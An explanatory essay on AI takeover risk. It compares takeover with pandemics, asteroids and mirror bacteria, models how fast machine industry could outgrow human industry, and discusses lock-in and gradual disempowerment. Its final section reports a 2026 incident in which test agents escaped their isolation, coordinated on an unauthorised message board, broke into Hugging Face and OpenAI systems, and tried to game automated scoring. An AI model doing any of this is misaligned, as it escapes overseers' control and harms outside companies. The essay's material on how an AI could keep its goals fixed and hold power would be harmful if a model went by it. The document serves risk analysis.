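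Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not recognise mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations would probably struggle to attack them too. In 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and asked researchers not to create them unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. The group thought making one was at least a decade away.

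What would make this worse than an ordinary epidemic is that the bacteria might live in soil or water. In the epidemic model, infection dies down as infectious people become rare. If the environment infects a share λ of the remaining people every year, the share still uninfected after t years is at most

(1 − λ)^t.

If each person's yearly risk (λ) were 5%, about 8% of people would have escaped after fifty years and 0.6% after a hundred. There would be no lasting plateau unless people cleaned up the environment, protected themselves or developed immunity.

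The danger from mirror bacteria depends on several things that nobody has tested. They couldn't digest many ordinary nutrients, so they would have to live on simple molecules that have no mirror image, or get their energy from sunlight. They might grow too slowly to compete in the wild or to infect a healthy person. Mirror versions of existing drugs might also kill them. The concern is based on theory and on experiments with individual molecules.

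If the theory is right, an organism that replicates could remove the limit on harm that usually protects the last survivors, even without intelligence. Other limits would remain, such as the supply of nutrients. An organism can also evolve resistance to a new drug only after the drug is in use, whereas an AI could prepare in advance.

### Comparing a takeover with other disasters

RAND's 2024 assessment covers AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The evidence is much better for some of these risks than for others. Geologists can estimate that the largest eruptions happen about once every 15,000 years, and that an asteroid 3 kilometres wide hits Earth about once every 10 million. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. RAND gives no estimate for an AI catastrophe, calling the likelihood "deeply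 uncertain" and finding little data or rigorous modelling.

The assessment also lists measures that could help people respond and recover, such as stockpiling food before a nuclear war, evacuating land near a volcano, or developing drugs faster in a pandemic. For AI, the entry on response and recovery is "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. That entry is about planning, so it doesn't mean that recovery would be impossible, and it isn't evidence that the harm would keep growing.

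RAND expects that one of AI's most serious effects will be to make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, so the distinction between a takeover and other disasters is partly artificial. If an AI used a pathogen to gain control, deaths from the disease might rise and then level off, as in any severe pandemic. The growth of machine industry could then cause further harm over a much longer period.

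In the table below, the mirror bacteria and AI takeover cases are hypothetical. The takeover is by a self-sufficient AI that wants to expand. This is the only case in the table where the thing that replicates can also plan.

| Hazard | Source of energy | Replication | Adaptation to countermeasures | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | The bodies of its hosts | Yes | Mutation | Often 3–5 years, in waves | Usually years, with immunity and medicine |
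| Asteroid impact (Chicxulub) | The asteroid's motion | No | None | About 2 years without photosynthesis; 15–20 years of cold | Millions of years for species diversity |
| Large volcanic eruption | Heat inside the Earth | No | None | Main phase under a week; cooling for 3–5 years or longer | Depends largely on food supplies |
| Nuclear war and winter | Warheads and burning cities | No | Decisions by the governments at war | Years of cold after the fighting | Uncertain; famine could kill more people than the war |
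| Invasive species | Food in the new habitat | Yes | Evolution | Often indefinite | Rarely complete; extinct species don't return |
| Mirror bacteria | Simple nutrients or sunlight | Yes | Evolution | Possibly indefinite | Unknown |
| AI takeover | Fuel and sunlight, later perhaps other stars | Yes | Planning, including in advance | Until the AI reaches a physical limit, stops wanting more or loses control | Unknown |

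## Whether people could stop the growth or recover from it

Unlike an asteroid impact, the growth of a machine industry would take years, and for part of that time people could interrupt it by cutting off its electricity, refusing to work for it or destroying its factories. If its capacity compounded, each of these measures would work less well the longer people waited.

People would have few options once AI systems had effectively all the power on Earth. People would have a much better chance while hostile machines still controlled only a small part of the economy.

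### How soon the machines could overtake

Suppose that hostile AI systems control 1% of world industry and double it every year, while people control the other 99% and their economy grows at 3%. The machines catch up after t years, where

0.01 × 2^t = 0.99 × 1.03^t.

Solving for t gives ln 99 / (ln 2 − ln 1.03), or about 6.9 years. In the table, world industry starts at 100.

| Year | Machine industry | Human industry | Machine share |
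|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 115 | 22% |
| 7 | 128 | 122 | 51% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 133 | 89% |

How long the machines take to catch up depends heavily on their doubling time. If they double every 2.2 years, the slowest of Binder's estimates for plants that run day and night, they take 16 years. If they double every ten years, they take about 116. The starting share matters much less. With yearly doubling, machines that began with 0.1% of industry would take only three and a half years longer than machines that began with 1%.

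Now let people fight back by destroying, every year, machine capacity equal to 5% of their own industry. The machines still grow if their industry is larger than a certain fraction of the human one:

0.05 / (ln 2 − ln 1.03) ≈ 0.075.

If people start destroying the machine industry within about three years, they eventually eliminate all of it, but if they start later with the same effort, they only slow its growth. Doubling the effort gives them just one more year to start, which is the main reason timing matters so much. Acting that early is politically awkward because in year three the machines still have only 7% of industry and may not have hurt anyone.

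### What people could do at each stage

While the machines still needed human workers, people could stop them without weapons. Technicians could strike, power companies could disconnect data centres, and chip makers could stop deliveries. But enough people, including some who were making money from the machines, would have to recognise the danger and agree to act. Kulveit and colleagues point out that unions lose leverage when employers can replace workers with AI, so this power would probably fade in one industry after another.

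A strike would not stop machines that could run everything themselves. But in the third year people would still have more than nine-tenths of the world's industry, and they could blockade the machines' mines, cut their power lines or bomb their factories. Some of these measures would also hurt people, particularly if the hostile systems shared a grid or data centres with hospitals and banks.

By the fifth year, a conflict might be more even than the 22% share suggests. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, while the machines could put all their output into fighting. So after about four and a half years, the machines' output would match what people have to spare. But people could cut their consumption in an emergency, and machines that made only weapons would stop growing.

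By the tenth year people would have no realistic way to resist unless the AI systems turned on one another. People might still be able to hide or refuse orders, but neither would have much effect on the AI systems' industry, which would be almost eight times the size of the human one.

A side's share of industry is only a rough guide to its power. A small country with nuclear weapons can deter a much larger one, and an AI with 1% of industry might win in the first year if it also controlled the software that everyone else relied on. The example assumes that people and machines fight over factories, which would favor people more than a fight over computer systems.

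### Bounded and permanent loss of control

Stix and colleagues rated loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence, and divided loss of control into three categories. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps with great effort and expense. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

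The boundary between the first two categories is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure taken from a 2011 American assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the harm. Eight of those were bounded, and the other four ended in extinction. In one bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People manage to take the systems offline, but recovery is slow.

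Stix and colleagues found it too difficult to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both scales. A disaster that people could stop in a day therefore gets the same persistence score as an equally costly one that goes on for decades. Persistence also covers only whether people can interrupt the harm, not whether they can repair the damage afterwards.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes another system, which grades incidents mainly by where they happen. Its five levels range from incidents in controlled research settings, through those in systems in everyday use, to systemic and widespread ones. This could give an earlier warning than a dollar threshold, because an incident can spread widely before it costs very much.

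Sienicki and Sienicki look more directly at whether people can recover. Besides extinction and permanent disempowerment, they define a third outcome, irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Recovery wouldn't require restoring today's institutions or technology, so a society that lost most of its computers but could still govern itself and develop might count as recovered.

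Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step towards a permanent disaster isn't evidence for the other steps. Anyone predicting such a disaster has to explain why the harm would spread, why people would fail to stop it, and why they would fail to recover. If attempts to stop a spreading disaster failed half the time, and recovery then failed a fifth of the time, one disaster in ten would be permanent. But they also note that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. A disaster that people failed to stop might already have wrecked what they needed to recover, which would make the share of permanent disasters higher than one in ten.

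In the overtaking example, an AI with the same aims and methods could cause either kind of loss, depending on when people acted. If they acted in the second year, they might lose factories and power stations but keep control of their future. If they waited until the tenth, the loss would probably be permanent.

### Why an AI might hold power for so long

Human regimes that seemed permanent have often collapsed within a lifetime. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could remove most causes of such collapses. The paper argues that this would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

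Foreign armies ended some regimes, such as Nazi Germany, which was meant to last a thousand years and lasted 12. But an AI that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Other regimes changed when their leaders died and successors had different ideas, but an AI wouldn't age. Not aging may matter less than it seems, since Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis which found that dictators would last only about four years longer on average if they didn't age.

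The need for human supporters is probably a bigger weakness. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and police, who can launch a coup or refuse to stop one. Kulveit and colleagues add that states have needed their citizens for labour and taxes, which gave rulers a reason to treat them tolerably. An AI that ran its own factories and security forces wouldn't need any of these people.

It could also preserve its goals almost perfectly. Say that an AI stores three copies of a piece of data, that each copy has a probability p of going wrong, and that it always trusts the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong is

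3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If each copy has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that most of three copies fail is about 0.03%, and with five copies it is about 0.001%. The calculation works only if the copies fail independently. A meteorite that hit a computer would destroy every copy inside it, so the AI would need to keep some elsewhere.

An AI would have to keep learning, and new experiences might change its values even if its original goals were stored perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could consult freshly restarted copies of its original version before important decisions, or have many slightly different copies vote. They regard keeping the values stable as less certain than storing the goals or defending the institution.

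Permanent control may be especially uncertain for a misaligned AI. If the AI built a more capable successor, it might fail to pass on its aims, just as its developers failed to give it theirs. It could avoid this by copying itself exactly, but then it wouldn't improve. The paper suggests that a very cautious institution could stop technological progress altogether. An AI that did this might stay in power indefinitely while its industry hardly grew, so permanent control doesn't imply that harm would keep compounding.

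An AI regime wouldn't have to be secure from the start. Imagine that it has a 1% chance of falling in each year of its first decade, and that this annual risk halves every ten years. The risks add up to

10% + 5% + 2.5% + … = 20%,

so the chance that it never falls is about e^(−0.2), or 82%. A regime whose risk stayed at 1% a year would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. In the first case, about half of the total chance that it ever falls comes in the first ten years. People who hoped to outlast such an AI might therefore do worse than people who resisted early, even if early resistance usually failed.

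Several things could break a lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues think an alien civilisation is the most likely to do so, since it might already be stronger than the AI when they met. Usable resources will also run out eventually, and unexpected physical phenomena may matter over such long periods. Ordinary natural disasters would be less of a threat, because the AI could keep copies of itself all over the world and use energy sources that don't need sunlight.

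People would have few opportunities to stop the harm from growing or to recover from it, because an institution with uncontested dominance could watch everyone with few resources. It would only have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space. But this assumes that the AI is already dominant and that all its parts stay loyal. A takeover by several AI systems with different aims might be much less stable, though people wouldn't necessarily benefit if one of them overthrew another.

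### Harm that accumulates without a takeover

People might also lose the ability to reverse course even if no AI attacks them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh describes how smaller problems such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses could build on one another. Each would weaken institutions that people need to deal with the others. Eventually a modest shock might cause a collapse from which society couldn't recover.

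For example, a society might start with a resilience score of 100, lose five points a year to AI-related problems, and regain two through repairs. In year ten it would have 70 points and could survive a shock that removes 50. By year twenty it would have only 40, and the same shock would destroy it, even though the underlying damage had grown by a steady three points a year. The example assumes that society never gets better at repairs, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate where the critical threshold would be, so the argument shows a possible route to collapse more than a probable one.

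Kulveit and colleagues argue that reversal would become harder because fewer people will train for a profession they expect machines to take over, and companies will spend money on AI instead of on training people. If a tenth of all electricians left every year and nobody replaced them, 35% would remain after ten years and only 12% after twenty. If each electrician could then train one new one every five years, and nobody else left, rebuilding the workforce would take about eight years after a ten-year decline and fifteen after a twenty-year decline.

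Political resistance could weaken at the same time. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies would have more money to influence it. Individuals who refused to use AI might find it harder to work or take part in public life. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, people would have the least reason to object while wages are rising, which is when objecting would be most effective.

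Kulveit and colleagues think that people could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food.

Reversal can remain possible even as it gets harder. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate a great deal to machines and still keep the right to decide, ways to replace the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a country could train more electricians than it needed or require hospitals to practise working without AI. This would be expensive, and competitors that didn't do it would have an advantage, so it would probably work best if countries agreed to do it.

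### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

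The message board began on 8 July and the attack on 11 July. METR reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but it doesn't know why so many ended then. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. A security alert that day led the company to start shutting down the tests, and on 20 July it connected the activity to Hugging Face. It also quarantined the model that was mainly responsible.

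According to The Record, Hugging Face had already announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

So people regained control within two weeks and without any lasting loss of power, but they had missed an earlier chance. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. In early July, staff rebuilt an internal service after an outage. This happened to erase the agents' earlier message board, but they soon created another. The staff handling the outage hadn't realised how much the agents were communicating.

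The board grew from one agent to about 700 in less than three days, which is more than nine doublings, as more of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched for its tests found it. The agents weren't copying themselves, but their access did build on itself, because agents shared what they discovered and others used it to get further.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could cheat. They weren't trying to take over the world. OpenAI says the effort didn't improve their scores. The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate in ways their developers didn't intend, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with lasting power.

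METR's findings also have limits. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says that any important omission was explained. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say those agents were often unreliable.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra agrees and says it might be the last one. The agents reached another company's working systems, but Stix and colleagues would probably have to class the incident as a deviation unless the damage exceeded $1.4 billion. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes changes to containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response that might catch a similar group of agents sooner.

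The quick recovery is weak evidence that people could stop a machine industry. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI owned, and the company could end their runs without fighting its way into a building. The agents had no mines, power stations or robots, so the incident doesn't show how fast machines would build more of them, or whether people could shut down an industry that defended itself.

The time scales are different too. Eleven days passed between the new message board and the security alert, long enough for software agents to break into two companies. An industry that doubled every year would grow by about 2% in that time. People could take weeks to discover it without it growing much, but if they then spent three years arguing about what to do, it would grow to eight times its size.
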